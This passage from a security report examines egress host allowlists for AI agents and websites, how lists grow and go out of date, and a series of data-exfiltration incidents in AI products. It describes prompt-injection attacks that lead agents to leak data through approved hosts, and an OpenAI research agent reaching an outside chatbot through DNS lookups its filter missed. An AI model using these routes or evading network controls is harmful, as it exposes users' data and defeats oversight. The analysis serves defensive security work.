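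A host list allows everything available from the listed hosts, while a nonce allows one item that the page's author chose. Site owners can also use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a script's content, so that the browser runs only that exact script. This works well for code that never changes.

Nonces alone broke many sites, because scripts often load other scripts. A map script might load one script for the controls and another for the traffic display, and neither would carry the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed the keyword 'strict-dynamic'. With this keyword, the browser also trusts scripts added by a script it already trusts, and it ignores any host list for scripts in the same policy.

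A Google team first tried a host list on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. In 2015 the team had to make five major changes to the list to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 long paths and still included a JSONP service that let attackers bypass the policy. The team then switched to nonces with 'strict-dynamic'. This took no rewriting because the scripts already carried nonces, and the policy had needed no further changes by the time the paper appeared. This evidence comes from one application at the company that designed the method, but Google also adopted the method for Google Photos and several other products with little effort.

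Nonces have weaknesses too. If a trusted script builds the address of the next script from text that an attacker can influence, a host list would limit the attacker to approved hosts, but with 'strict-dynamic' the browser will load the script from any host. Site owners who want both protections can send two policies, one with nonces and one with a host list, and the browser will run only scripts that satisfy both.

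Roth and colleagues warn that common libraries can accidentally extend trust to other scripts. When jQuery's function for inserting HTML into a page receives HTML that contains a script, it adds the script in a way that 'strict-dynamic' accepts. An attacker can exploit this only if the page already passes text they control to that function, so the risk is narrower than with AngularJS on an approved host. A nonce also has to be new each time, but some sites reuse theirs. *The Nonce-nce of Web Security* (2023) investigates this mistake.

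Nonces cover only scripts and style sheets, which is their most important limit for AI products. Images and connections still depend on host lists, so even a perfect nonce policy would not have stopped the attacks on Bard, Superhuman and Copilot, which used images. To get a similar benefit for outgoing data, a product would have to approve each request instead of each host, as a signed media proxy does for images.

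### Content Security Policy today

Many more sites have a policy now than in 2016. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac found one on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% the year before. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, counted 170,057 sites with a policy among the million most popular, up from 1,365 in August 2015. The June 2026 count is about 21% of the sites that responded, which is close to HTTP Archive's figure.

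Most policies in HTTP Archive's data, as in PerimeterX's 2020 count, only require encrypted connections or control which sites can embed the page. Three quarters of the policies in HTTP Archive's data are at most 86 characters long, which leaves room for no more than two or three host names. The 2016 median of 12 hosts counted each distinct policy once, so it describes sites that had written their own, whereas HTTP Archive counts a stock policy again for every site that uses it.

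Nonces have spread among the sites that do control scripts:

| Keyword in the script rules | 2016, distinct policies | 2025, websites |
|---|---|---|
| 'unsafe-inline' | 87% | 92% |
| 'unsafe-eval' | 82% | 77% |
| A nonce | 0.9% | about 20% |
| 'strict-dynamic' | Newly proposed | about 10% |

The columns count different things, so small differences between them mean little, but the rise in nonces is too large to be explained by this. The 92% for 'unsafe-inline' overstates the problem, because browsers ignore the keyword when a policy also has a nonce, and many sites include it only for old browsers. Even if every site with a nonce also has the keyword, about 72% of these sites still have 'unsafe-inline' and no nonce.

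Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives lower figures from Helme's crawl, with 'unsafe-inline' in 46.8% of policies and 'strict-dynamic' in 1.6%, but these are shares of all policies, including the many that have no script rules. Report URI, which Helme founded, sells policy monitoring and has an interest in showing that most policies are weak, but anyone can easily check its counts against the public raw data.

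Google now tells developers in web.dev's *Strict CSP* that a policy allowing a host such as www.googleapis.com is probably not effective against cross-site scripting. Dropbox and the banks Klarna and Monzo use nonces with 'strict-dynamic', according to Report URI's *CSP at Google*. Site owners who still list hosts mostly choose the same ones as in 2016. In HTTP Archive's mobile data, nine of the ten most common entries belong to Google, including www.google-analytics.com and www.gstatic.com, and the tenth belongs to Facebook.

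## How lists grow longer and go out of date

The 2016 measurements suggest that short host lists are much safer than long ones, but lists seldom stay short. People complain when a task fails because a host they need isn't listed, but they have no reason to look for unneeded hosts, since those don't make tasks fail.

### From request to neglect

Suppose an agent at Acme is building a program that needs a package from packages.example.com. The egress proxy refuses the connection, and the build fails. A developer asks the administrator to add the host. The administrator sees a well-known service and a colleague who can't work, and approves the entry within the hour. The build succeeds, and the developer closes the request.

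A year later the team switches to a different package, and the build stops contacting packages.example.com. Nothing alerts the team that the host is no longer needed, so the entry stays. The developer has since moved to another project, and an administrator who finds the entry can't easily tell whether some yearly job still depends on it. Removing it might cause an outage that people would blame on the administrator, while keeping it causes no visible problem.

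The length a list reaches depends on removals as much as on requests. If an administrator adds a entries a month and removes a fraction r of the existing ones, the list grows until the two balance, at

n = a / r.

If a list gains two entries a month and loses 1% of its entries a month, it levels off at 200 entries. With no removals, it keeps growing. If every entry expired after a year unless someone asked to keep it, the list would level off at 24 entries plus the renewed ones.

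Vendors' setup guides also ask users to add hosts. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tells users of Claude Code's cloud service to keep the default list and add CodeRabbit's own hosts. Augment Code's *Network configuration* recommends a wildcard for all the company's subdomains as the simplest approach. This advice makes sense for vendors because they hear from customers when their products can't connect.

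### The 205 entries in "Permission Denied"

The long list for coding agents that *Permission Denied* used in August 2026 has 205 entries. Of these, 202 match the current default for Claude Code on the web, as given in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. The other three are for OpenRouter, the service through which the researchers reached the models.

At least 90 of the entries name hosts of services where any member of the public can open an account and then publish, store or collect data:

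| Kind of service | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Package registries | 37 | registry.npmjs.org, pypi.org, rubygems.org |
| Code hosting | 24 | github.com, gitlab.com, sourceforge.net |
| Container registries | 9 | hub.docker.com, ghcr.io |
| Monitoring services | 8 | *.sentry.io, *.datadoghq.com |
| Cloud platforms | 6 | *.amazonaws.com, storage.googleapis.com |
| Model services | 6 | api.anthropic.com, openrouter.ai |

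An attacker could not use all 90 hosts to receive data, because some, such as codeload.github.com, only deliver downloads. On the other hand, the count leaves out registries whose staff vet new publishers. An attacker could use the monitoring services in the same way as they could use Google Analytics.

The list also has nine exact entries that have no effect because wildcards on the list already cover them. For example, *.ubuntu.com covers archive.ubuntu.com and security.ubuntu.com. These duplicates cause no errors, so nobody has to remove them.

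The researchers also recorded what happens when entries are missing. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks. The official solutions to 36 of these tasks needed at least one host, and together they used 30 domains. The list covered nine of these domains, and the researchers deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the tasks.

The host list alone made only one task impossible. That task required a file from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. For the other tasks, an approved host had the same material or a substitute. Because Hugging Face was not on the list, the researchers' own solution in one case fetched a model's files from an Amazon storage address covered by the approved wildcard *.amazonaws.com. The wildcard made up for the missing entry, which helps explain why administrators keep wildcards, but it also let in files from a site the researchers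 had chosen not to approve.

Missing entries still caused many refused connections, a visible sign of error that surplus entries did not produce. Under the strictest policy, 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records included at least one refusal, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each.

Task completion rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points for all 12 agents under that policy. But the policy also restricted file access and administrator rights, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the host list. The researchers did not measure how much security the restrictions provided.

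### Entries that software adds by itself

Software can add hosts to the list without anyone requesting them. Anthropic offers a version of its desktop application for companies that run Claude through Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* explains that this version sends conversations only to the company's chosen provider. By default, it also adds api.anthropic.com to the agent's host list so that Claude Code can send usage statistics from inside the sandbox. An administrator can prevent this by turning off what Anthropic calls non-essential telemetry.

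The statistics contain no prompts or answers, but the new entry also lets the agent upload files to outsiders' accounts, unless the product checks the credential, as Cowork now does.

If the administrator sets up the company's own log collector, the application also adds that collector's host to the list. The same risk arises if a monitoring company with many customers runs the collector.

One advantage of automatic entries is that the software can track why it added them and remove them when the reason no longer applies. Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, does this in one case. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, if a company sets up an internal copy of the Python package index, the application removes the public index's three entries from the list. Users can override the removal by adding them back. GitHub's hosts stay on the list permanently, even though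 the application does not require GitHub.

### Approval prompts as a brake

Asking a person to approve each new host should slow the growth of a list, but a single approval can still create a lasting entry. In Claude Code, a user who approves a connection can also choose not to be asked about that host again.

People rarely refuse such prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates cover every kind of action, from editing files to running commands. Most of the requests were probably safe, so even an attentive user would have approved most of them.

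A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Each session included a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, a new host name should be harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command, because users can't tell from the name who can open an account there.

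An administrator who reviews a few requests a week may do better than a developer who faces dozens of prompts a day. Users reject more when there is more to read. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Permanent approvals are also becoming more common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These rules cover commands rather than hosts, but users create both kinds to avoid answering the same question repeatedly.

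### Seven years of website policies

Agent products are too new to show how a list develops over many years, but websites have a longer record. The Internet Archive saves copies of web pages with their headers, including any Content Security Policy. In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used these copies to follow 10,000 highly ranked websites from 2012 to 2018.

Over the seven years, 1,233 of the sites enforced a policy for at least a day. At the end of the period, about 10% of sites with a policy were still changing it at least once a month. The rate had been higher before, and the researchers attribute the fall to the many newer policies that only require encrypted connections and rarely need changes, rather than to host lists becoming more stable.

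Some changes added no hosts. Airbnb changed its policy 222 times between May 2015 and December 2017, but only to update the hashes of its scripts. During that time, the policy let any encrypted site supply scripts, so it had no effective host list.

Airbnb's list of approved sites began with 17 in November 2014, in a test mode that reports violations without blocking anything. By 27 March 2015 the list had 21 sites, and the next day Airbnb approved every encrypted site instead. It did not settle on enforcing a limited list until March 2018, with 33 sites. Pinterest's list grew from 15 sites to 23 in about three years before the company moved to nonces, and it kept growing afterwards because older browsers still needed it.

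A list can also shrink. GitHub approved five sites for scripts in November 2013 but eventually needed only one, because it moved all its scripts to a host of its own. The median length across all sites stayed fairly stable, while the longest lists passed 200 entries. The median could have stayed stable even if individual lists kept growing, because new sites with new lists joined the sample every year.

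Roth and colleagues found 63 sites whose owners had tried to restrict content and then given up. On 25 of them, the lists had contained a growing number of other companies' hosts, and the researchers think the work of maintaining those lists was the likely reason the owners quit.

Outsiders also can't easily work out why an entry is there. The researchers compared 106 changes to Airbnb's list of approved sites with the content of its pages and could explain only 25, even after following links from the start page. Airbnb's staff would know more, but a new administrator who inherits a list without notes is in much the same position as the researchers.

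### Three ways an entry goes out of date

An entry can become unsafe even if no one edits it. The host may gain a function, its name may pass to a new owner, or the company may stop needing the host.

#### The host gains a new function

Anthropic launched its Files API in May 2025. A company that had approved api.anthropic.com the year before, so that its agents could reach the model, had no file storage to consider in its review. Since the launch, the same entry has also allowed uploads to any customer's account. The company didn't have to approve the host again, and its proxy couldn't detect the difference.

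Anthropic describes the same problem with tools that run on someone else's server. A company can inspect a program installed on its own machines and keep using that version, but the operator of a remote tool can change how it works at any time after the company approves it.

#### The name changes owner

If the owner of a domain name lets it expire, anyone can register it and run a server there. Any agent whose list still contains the name can then send data to the new owner's server.

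Roth and colleagues looked for such domains on the 373 sites that approved at least one named domain for scripts. They found that 50 of these sites, or 13%, had trusted a domain that an attacker could have abused:

| Problem | Domains | Sites affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired or never registered | 16 | 15 | sushissl.com, on Zomato's list for 39 days |
| Probable typing error | 11 | 11 | optmster.com, on Experian's list for 7 months |
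| Name that led to a private network address | 15 | 26 | marketo.net, on Dropbox's list for 3 months |

The misspelled entries were wrong from the start, but like the expired names, they stayed on the lists because they cause no errors themselves. An error occurs only because the correct name is missing, and an administrator who adds it may leave the misspelled one in place.

In the third group, an attacker would have needed to be on the same local network as the visitor, because private addresses work only within a network. This risk is narrower than the risk from an expired domain name, which anyone can buy.

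The 13% counts sites that had a problem at any time in seven years, so the share at any one moment was lower. The true total may be higher, because the researchers had daily registration records only from 2016. They studied scripts, but a domain's new owner can also read any data that browsers or agents send to it.

In 2025 the security company Noma demonstrated ForcedLeak, an attack that used an expired domain to get data out of Salesforce's AI agent, Agentforce. The agent handles customer records, which outsiders can add text to through a form on a company's website. Hidden instructions in such a form led the agent to put customer data into an image address. The Content Security Policy allowed the image because it still listed my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain that had expired and was for sale, as Salesforce Ben reports. Noma told Salesforce on 28 July, and Salesforce began enforcing a list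 of trusted URLs for its agents on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) adds that the company also regained control of the domain. The new list blocks unapproved addresses, but Salesforce will have to keep it up to date as well.

#### The need for the entry ends

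The default list for Claude Code on the web includes rubyforge.org, a Ruby code-hosting site that closed in 2014. It also includes jcenter.bintray.com, the address of a collection of Java software that stopped accepting new packages in 2021. Both entries were already out of date when Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, and they may have come from an older list. *Permission Denied* then copied them into its own list.

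An unused entry does little harm while a responsible owner keeps the domain. If the owner lets the domain expire, the list will still allow connections to it after someone else registers it. No task will fail then, because no task has used the host for years.

#### What a review can catch

Each kind of change requires a different check:

| Change | Where an administrator can find it | Would the proxy's log of normal traffic show it? |
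|---|---|---|
| New function | The operator's release notes and documentation | No |
| New owner | Domain registration records | No |
| Need has ended | A long period without requests | Yes |

The third is the easiest to automate. A program can find every entry that no agent has used for, say, 90 days, and the administrator can suspend those entries before deleting them. If a yearly job then fails, someone will report it, and the administrator can restore the entry in a minute.

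A program can also check when each domain's registration will expire, but this check doesn't show whether a company has sold the name or been sold. New functions are the hardest to track, especially for an entry such as *.amazonaws.com, which covers many services.

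## Why vendors keep finding the same flaw

An administrator can review entries and remove outdated ones, but that doesn't explain why careful companies launch products with unsafe entries. Companies have publicly dealt with this flaw since at least 2017. A dash means no public account gives the answer.

| Reported or published | Product | Approved host | What decided the recipient | First response | Repair |
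|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | GitHub's website | Google Analytics | Tracking ID | GitHub had ordered the test | Took the host off its image list |
| June 2020 | Online shops | Google Analytics | Tracking ID | Google cited its spam detection | – |
| Aug 2023 | Websites in general | Facebook, Hotjar and others | Account with the service | – | – |
| Sept 2023 | Google Bard | *.google.com | Script ID in the path | Confirmed a fix in a month | Probably an address filter |
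| Oct 2024 | ChatGPT | Names under windows.net | Subdomain | Leak still worked in 2025 | Stricter filter, about Aug 2025 |
| Jan 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | A Teams host | Second address in the request | – | Server change, May 2025 |
| July 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | An expired domain | Whoever registered it | Regained the domain | Enforced a list of trusted URLs |
| Oct 2025 | Claude chat | api.anthropic.com | API key | Closed as out of scope | Unfinished in March 2026 |
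| Dec 2025 | Superhuman | docs.google.com | Form ID in the path | Acted the next working day | Disabled the features |
| Jan 2026 | Claude Cowork | api.anthropic.com | API key | Planned an update | Proxy checks the credential |
| March 2026 | Claude chat | api.anthropic.com | API key | Fixed the hidden-text fault | Upload route "being addressed" |
| June 2026 | Copilot Enterprise Search (SearchLeak) | *.bing.com | Second address in the request | Rated it critical | Closed the reported route |
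| July–Aug 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | Bing | Second address in the request | – | Closed the route, Nov 2026 |

The table shows that the flaw recurs, but not how common it is. Companies whose lists work have nothing to disclose, and others may fix a leak without announcing it. Three research groups (Embrace The Red, PromptArmor and the former Aim team) reported seven of the ten leaks in AI products, so the table also reflects what they chose to examine.

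The August 2023 row comes from SensePost's *Dress Code* (2023), one of the few attempts to measure how common the flaw is. It examined the policies of the million most popular websites and found that 11,349, about 9% of those with a policy, approved a third-party service that an attacker could exploit. The figure includes sites where an attack was possible, whether or not any data leaked, and some of the services posed a risk of hostile scripts rather than outgoing data. Nobody has published a similar count for AI agents.

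### How Anthropic handled the Claude report

The best-documented case is the leak through Anthropic's Files API. Johann Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that passes researchers' findings to companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", saying it considered the leak a model safety issue.

Rehberger disagreed. He thought the fault was in the sandbox's default network settings, which made it a security vulnerability. Embrace The Red distinguishes safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries.

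According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic told him only after he published his findings that such leaks were in scope. He wrote in an update on 30 October that Anthropic should not have closed the report, and he attributed the mistake to a "process hiccup".

The route stayed open after Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report. Anthropic's documentation already warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 with the same host approved. PromptArmor published its demonstration about eleven weeks after Rehberger's report and described the flaw as acknowledged but not fixed. PromptArmor went public because Anthropic was leaving users to protect themselves while encouraging them to let Cowork organise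 their desktops.

Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Two months later the route reappeared in the ordinary Claude chat, where Rehberger had first found it. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, reports that researchers at Oasis Security used it to send a user's past conversations to an outside account.

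There are at least five possible explanations for this record, and they don't exclude one another.

### The product needs its vendor's host

Anthropic says that Cowork can't function without calling the company's own API. Products that run other companies' agents have the same need. Superconductor, a platform for coding agents, lets each agent reach its own provider in every access mode. According to Docker's *Policies*, the "Balanced" setting for its sandboxes already includes the APIs of AI providers. These documents are good evidence that vendors approve these hosts out of necessity.

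The wider record seems to fit this explanation too, since in eight of the ten AI cases the approved host belonged to the product's own vendor or, with Agentforce, used to. But only Anthropic has said that its product would stop working without the host. Copilot could presumably answer most questions without loading pictures from Bing. The explanation also can't account for ChatGPT or Superhuman, whose leaks went through other companies' hosts.

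Even in Cowork, the program that consults the model has to reach the API, but the code that the model writes to sort files or fill in a spreadsheet usually doesn't. Cowork originally ran both inside the virtual machine, so they shared one network exit. Anthropic later moved the program outside, because the whole product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The change shows that a vendor can separate the two.

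The argument that the host had to be on the list is weaker still in the Claude chat, where the setting that approved api.anthropic.com was supposedly for installing packages. That argument also doesn't explain why the proxy accepted anyone's key. Anthropic eventually fixed Cowork by restricting the credential while keeping the host on the list.

### Engineers think of a host as a place

Anthropic's admission that it had thought of the list as a "destination filter" is direct evidence for this explanation, but it is the only such statement from a vendor in the table, and Anthropic wrote it after the event. For the other companies, we can only infer the engineers' thinking from the lists they wrote.

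Anthropic's description of its earlier work on the Claude chat is consistent with the admission. Before launch, its engineers concentrated on protecting the company's own infrastructure and keeping customers' sandboxes separate. The leak moved data from one customer to another through the API, outside the sandboxes, so it didn't break that separation.

GitHub and Linus Särud had both explained the flaw by early 2018, and Rehberger noticed it on his second look at Claude's list. Engineers who kept making the mistake either didn't know about the flaw or hadn't been asked to check this list for it.

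Anthropic also attributes the leak to custom software, which it says is often the weakest part of a system. The virtual machine and other established components worked, while Anthropic's own proxy failed. The general point is sensible, but it doesn't explain this leak well, because the proxy checked the host as its designers intended. A mature proxy with the same list would have allowed the same upload. Browsers are among the most heavily tested programs, and they let card skimmers send data to Google Analytics for the same reason.

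### The server can't recognise an agent's request

Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish the Cowork upload from any other customer's, so the fix went inside the virtual machine. The company also says that when hidden instructions have led an agent to leak data, investigators later find only a successful, authorised call in the log.

This helps explain why companies learn about these leaks from other people. Outsiders found every leak in the table, including the one at GitHub, which had hired a firm to look. The pattern may be weaker than it appears, since a company that spots a leak in its own logs has little reason to disclose it.

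However, this explanation covers only one end of the connection. The virtual machine could identify the session behind the request and the credential that belonged to it, so a check there was possible from the start. Servers can sometimes do more too. For example, Google's VPC Service Controls, mentioned in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, put a boundary around a customer's use of Google's cloud services and limit where data can go even when the credential is valid. A provider that doesn't want to rely on a valid key alone can build something similar.

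It also doesn't explain the Copilot leaks, in which the attacker's address was inside a request to Bing or Teams. Microsoft's servers therefore received the unusual part of the request.

### Reports fall between safety and security teams

Anthropic's first reply to Rehberger shows that a report can fall into this gap. The attack starts with text that misleads a model, which sounds like a problem for the people who train it, and ends with a network rule allowing an upload it should block. A reviewer who considers only the misleading text will send the report to the wrong team or close it.

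But a misfiled report can only delay a repair. Anthropic corrected the classification after five days, and Cowork still launched with the flaw in January. The pattern also doesn't appear at every vendor. Google fixed Bard in about a month, Superhuman acted within three days, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same kind of public numbers as any other software flaw. OpenAI took about ten months to go from Rehberger's report to the stricter filter, but the reason isn't public. The evidence that misfiling causes repeated leaks across the industry comes largely from a single documented incident.

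### Vendors repair one product at a time

The order of events at Anthropic favours this explanation. The same host and upload function failed in the Claude chat in October, in Cowork in January and in the Claude chat again in March. Anthropic's account of the Cowork incident appears under the heading "Risk we missed" and doesn't mention the October report.

A shared entry on the list of trusted hosts, and the belief that it was safe, explain the flaw in the Claude chat and Cowork better than shared code does. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces the flaw to Claude Code and quotes Anthropic's statement that Cowork is built on "the very same foundations". But PromptArmor traces it to the Claude chat, as Rehberger's report does, and these products confine code in different ways. The chat runs it in containers on Anthropic's servers,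 Claude Code uses the security features of the user's operating system, and Cowork uses a virtual machine.

The lists are also configured separately, so a team that corrects one has not corrected the others. PromptArmor's guide to host lists gives different places to configure them for the Claude chat, Claude Code on a user's computer and Claude Code in the cloud. OpenAI's Codex likewise has one place for local use and another for the cloud.

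Vendors also tend to fix the part of an attack that a report describes most vividly. The Oasis researchers combined three faults. A link could open a Claude chat with hidden text already in the message box, the sandbox allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, and claude.com had a redirector that accepted any destination. Because Google Ads checked advertisements by host name, the redirector allowed an advertisement to display a claude.com address and take people elsewhere.

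Anthropic fixed the hidden text first, which stopped this attack but left the upload route open to instructions that arrived another way, such as in a document. Oasis's page, updated on 27 May 2026, still described the remaining faults as "currently being addressed", although Oasis may not have retested them by then.

Microsoft's record is similar, since its fix for SearchLeak left another route through Bing. Salesforce answered the expired-domain leak by enforcing a list of trusted URLs. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that researchers at Zenity had used DNS lookups to get customer records past that control. As in the earlier attack, their instructions came in through a public web form. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and the company completed its fix on 18 August. This was a related but different flaw, because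 no approved host passed the data to the attacker. But Salesforce's earlier fix had closed one way out while leaving outsiders able to plant instructions and the agent able to read the records.

The habit isn't limited to vendors. People had learned to distrust Google Analytics without asking whether data could leak through other services too. SensePost found about 6,000 sites that approved Google Analytics and 7,310 that approved Facebook. Many articles explained how data could leak through Google Analytics, but SensePost could find none about Facebook. Six of the eight services it examined had no easily found public write-up of this kind, even though the method of collecting data in one's own account was well known.

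Some repairs do address the method. OpenAI stopped judging links mainly by their host and began checking the exact address. Cowork's new proxy checks the credential. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's API fetch something from elsewhere, which goes beyond the upload that researchers had reported. The pattern of repeated leaks and partial repairs is documented, but its cause, which could be separate teams, deadlines or something else, has to be inferred.

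On this evidence, the belief that a host is a place best explains how the flaw gets into a new product, and narrow fixes best explain why it comes back. The other three explanations account for details, such as why the host was on the list and why nobody raised an alarm.

### Two designs from 2026

Anthropic expects other companies and laboratories to repeat this kind of failure. Two published designs for securing agents show how that could happen even when the designer assumes from the start that an attacker may take over the agent.

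Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes protections for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak could expose patients' records. The paper appeared in March 2026, two months after the Cowork disclosure. Each type of agent gets its own host list:

| Agents | Approved destinations |
|---|---|
| Research and development | api.anthropic.com, api.github.com, api.linear.app |
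| Operations | api.anthropic.com, hooks.slack.com, api.telegram.org |
| Security audit | The company's own machines, a Google Cloud address that supplies machine settings, api.anthropic.com |

Maiti calls the list the control that "breaks the exfiltration chains" in an earlier study of agents, and adds that it keeps an agent from reaching arbitrary webhook URLs (addresses where services accept messages from programs), whatever the agent's instructions. The first claim is partly right. In the incident he cites, an impostor got an agent to email damaging claims to its whole mailing list, and a list of trusted hosts that left out mail servers would have stopped those emails.

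The second claim is wrong for Slack. All Slack customers receive webhooks at hooks.slack.com, and the URL path determines whose channel gets the message. Telegram and GitHub also let anyone open an account and receive data there. All three lists include the host that had failed in Cowork.

Another control in the design, a credential proxy, might have helped. This separate program holds the company's keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never handles them. It also limits the rate, destination and size of those requests. If every request had to pass through the proxy, and the proxy replaced any key the agent supplied, an upload to an outsider's Anthropic account would fail.

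The paper describes neither condition. Kubernetes, the server-management system in this design, applies network rules to a whole pod, a group of programs that share one network address. The agent and the credential proxy are in the same pod, so the rules that let the proxy reach api.anthropic.com also let the agent reach it directly. Even a strict check on keys would not restrict who receives data sent through Slack, because the URL path determines the recipient.

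Maiti reports results from 90 days of operation, but they don't test the host lists, because the lists belong to the design the company was moving to. During those 90 days, the agents' outgoing traffic was unrestricted until March, when the company began filtering DNS lookups. The serious problems its audit found were exposed keys and badly protected files.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (October 2026) goes further by typically giving code sandboxes no outside connection and having the agent reach its tools through a gateway that checks what each request would do. Its sample rules let an agent propose code changes only in repositories approved for that agent. This deals with the code-host problem by checking the repository, which a list containing api.github.com can't do.

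The sample policy still relies on this assumption for the one outside host it approves, an address for Amazon's Bedrock model service that many Amazon customers share. The paper notes that data can leave through this address, but treats the model provider as the recipient and relies on contracts and rules about where data is stored. It doesn't cover the case where a hijacked agent uses another customer's credential there. If that customer's account logged its model requests, the customer could read the data in them. The paper reports no measurements and leaves attack tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the rest of the design would prevent this.

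The same sample policy also lets the agent look up any name in DNS. This gives the agent a convenient way to find the model's address, but it leaves open the kind of route that Zenity had used against Salesforce a few months earlier.

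## What host lists still stop, and checks that identify the recipient

A host list blocks an attacker from receiving stolen data on their own server, which is the simplest place to receive it, so the list is worth keeping even when some of its entries are unsafe. To stop the remaining leaks, a company needs checks that look at more of the request than its host.

### The case for a host list

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs when the malicious request was hidden among routine setup steps. Anthropic writes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. It relies instead on environmental limits, including file restrictions that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and a block on the outgoing request.

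The 25 runs all used one prompt, and Anthropic doesn't report repeating them with these limits in place. Its conclusion that only such limits hold is therefore based on how they work, not on a measurement. With a host list, the proxy refuses every connection to a server that isn't on the list, however convincing the prompt was.

The same rule stops requests for images on an attacker's server, skimmers that use misspelled host names, and redirects to unlisted hosts, provided the browser or proxy checks each request. Google's policy for Bard and Microsoft's for Copilot both blocked the researchers' own servers, so they had to look for an approved service.

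NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents, has a "Personal" setting that approves any host name on the two standard web ports, rather than only those on a list. NVIDIA warns that an agent with this setting can, without anyone's approval, send files or credentials to any service it can reach.

With a list in place, an attacker needs an approved service that outsiders can receive data through, and a way to make the agent use it. This can take work. The Aim researchers had to rule out redirectors and SharePoint before they found the fetching function in Teams. If the route needs an account, the provider can close the account and investigators can try to trace its owner. A vendor can also end the attack for all its customers with one change, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

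How much work an attacker must do to get data out depends on the easiest allowed host to exploit. If the list includes a public code host or npm's registry, the attacker needs only a free account. Finding an obscure route may take weeks, but once someone publishes it, others can reuse it until the vendor closes it.

A host list also can't stop traffic that the network filter doesn't check. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) recounts that a research agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups, which the agent's network filter didn't cover. Ghosh's open-source sandbox gives the agent's virtual machine no network card. A program outside the machine looks up names and makes every connection, and a request to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

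Even this careful design has the usual weakness at approved hosts, which Ghosh sums up as "Who, not what". Its ready-made list for Go software allows a service that fetches packages from any host the caller names. An agent could use that service to pass data to a host of its choice. Ghosh says the only fix is a shorter list.

### Keeping a secret in is different from keeping an attacker's key out

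Tracekit Box protects the company's own credentials by binding each one to named hosts. Suppose an operator binds a GitHub token to api.github.com. The agent has only a placeholder inside the virtual machine, a string that is useless elsewhere. When the agent sends the placeholder to api.github.com in the right header, the proxy replaces it with the real token. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it reads, and removes the real token from replies in case the server repeats it.

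In Ghosh's tests, the real secret reached its approved server, and the proxy blocked the placeholder when it appeared in a different header. Tests with malformed input also exposed a flaw that allowed a real secret to be sent to another site, and Ghosh fixed it. The tests were scripted, and nobody has yet studied what a capable agent would do if told to escape.

Secret binding would have helped in Anthropic's exercise, because an agent can't send credentials that were never in its sandbox. It doesn't stop the upload of Tuesday's meeting notes, because the notes aren't a registered secret and the key used to upload them belongs to the attacker. The proxy checks only for secrets its operator registered, so it lets the attacker's key through like any other text.

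To stop that upload, the proxy has to reject every credential except the right one. A company can easily miss the difference because both measures use a proxy that handles keys.

### Accepting only the session's own credential

Anthropic's repair for Cowork makes this check. Each virtual machine receives a token for its session, with narrower permissions than the user's own login. A proxy inside the machine decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token. If c(r) is the credential in request r and s is the session's token, the rule for the API becomes

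r passes if host(r) ∈ L and c(r) = s.

An upload with the attacker's key now fails, even though its host is still on the list. Only the user's account can receive the file, where previously any of a million accounts could.

Anthropic couldn't put this check on its servers because the attacker's key is valid there. The attacker may be a paying customer who uploads files from their own computer every day. An upload from the victim's machine with the same key looks identical, so refusing it would also mean refusing the attacker's ordinary uploads. The virtual machine can distinguish them because it holds the session's token.

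Code that took full control of the virtual machine could try to disable a proxy running inside it. Anthropic enforces two of the machine's six main isolation measures from outside so that they would survive such a takeover.

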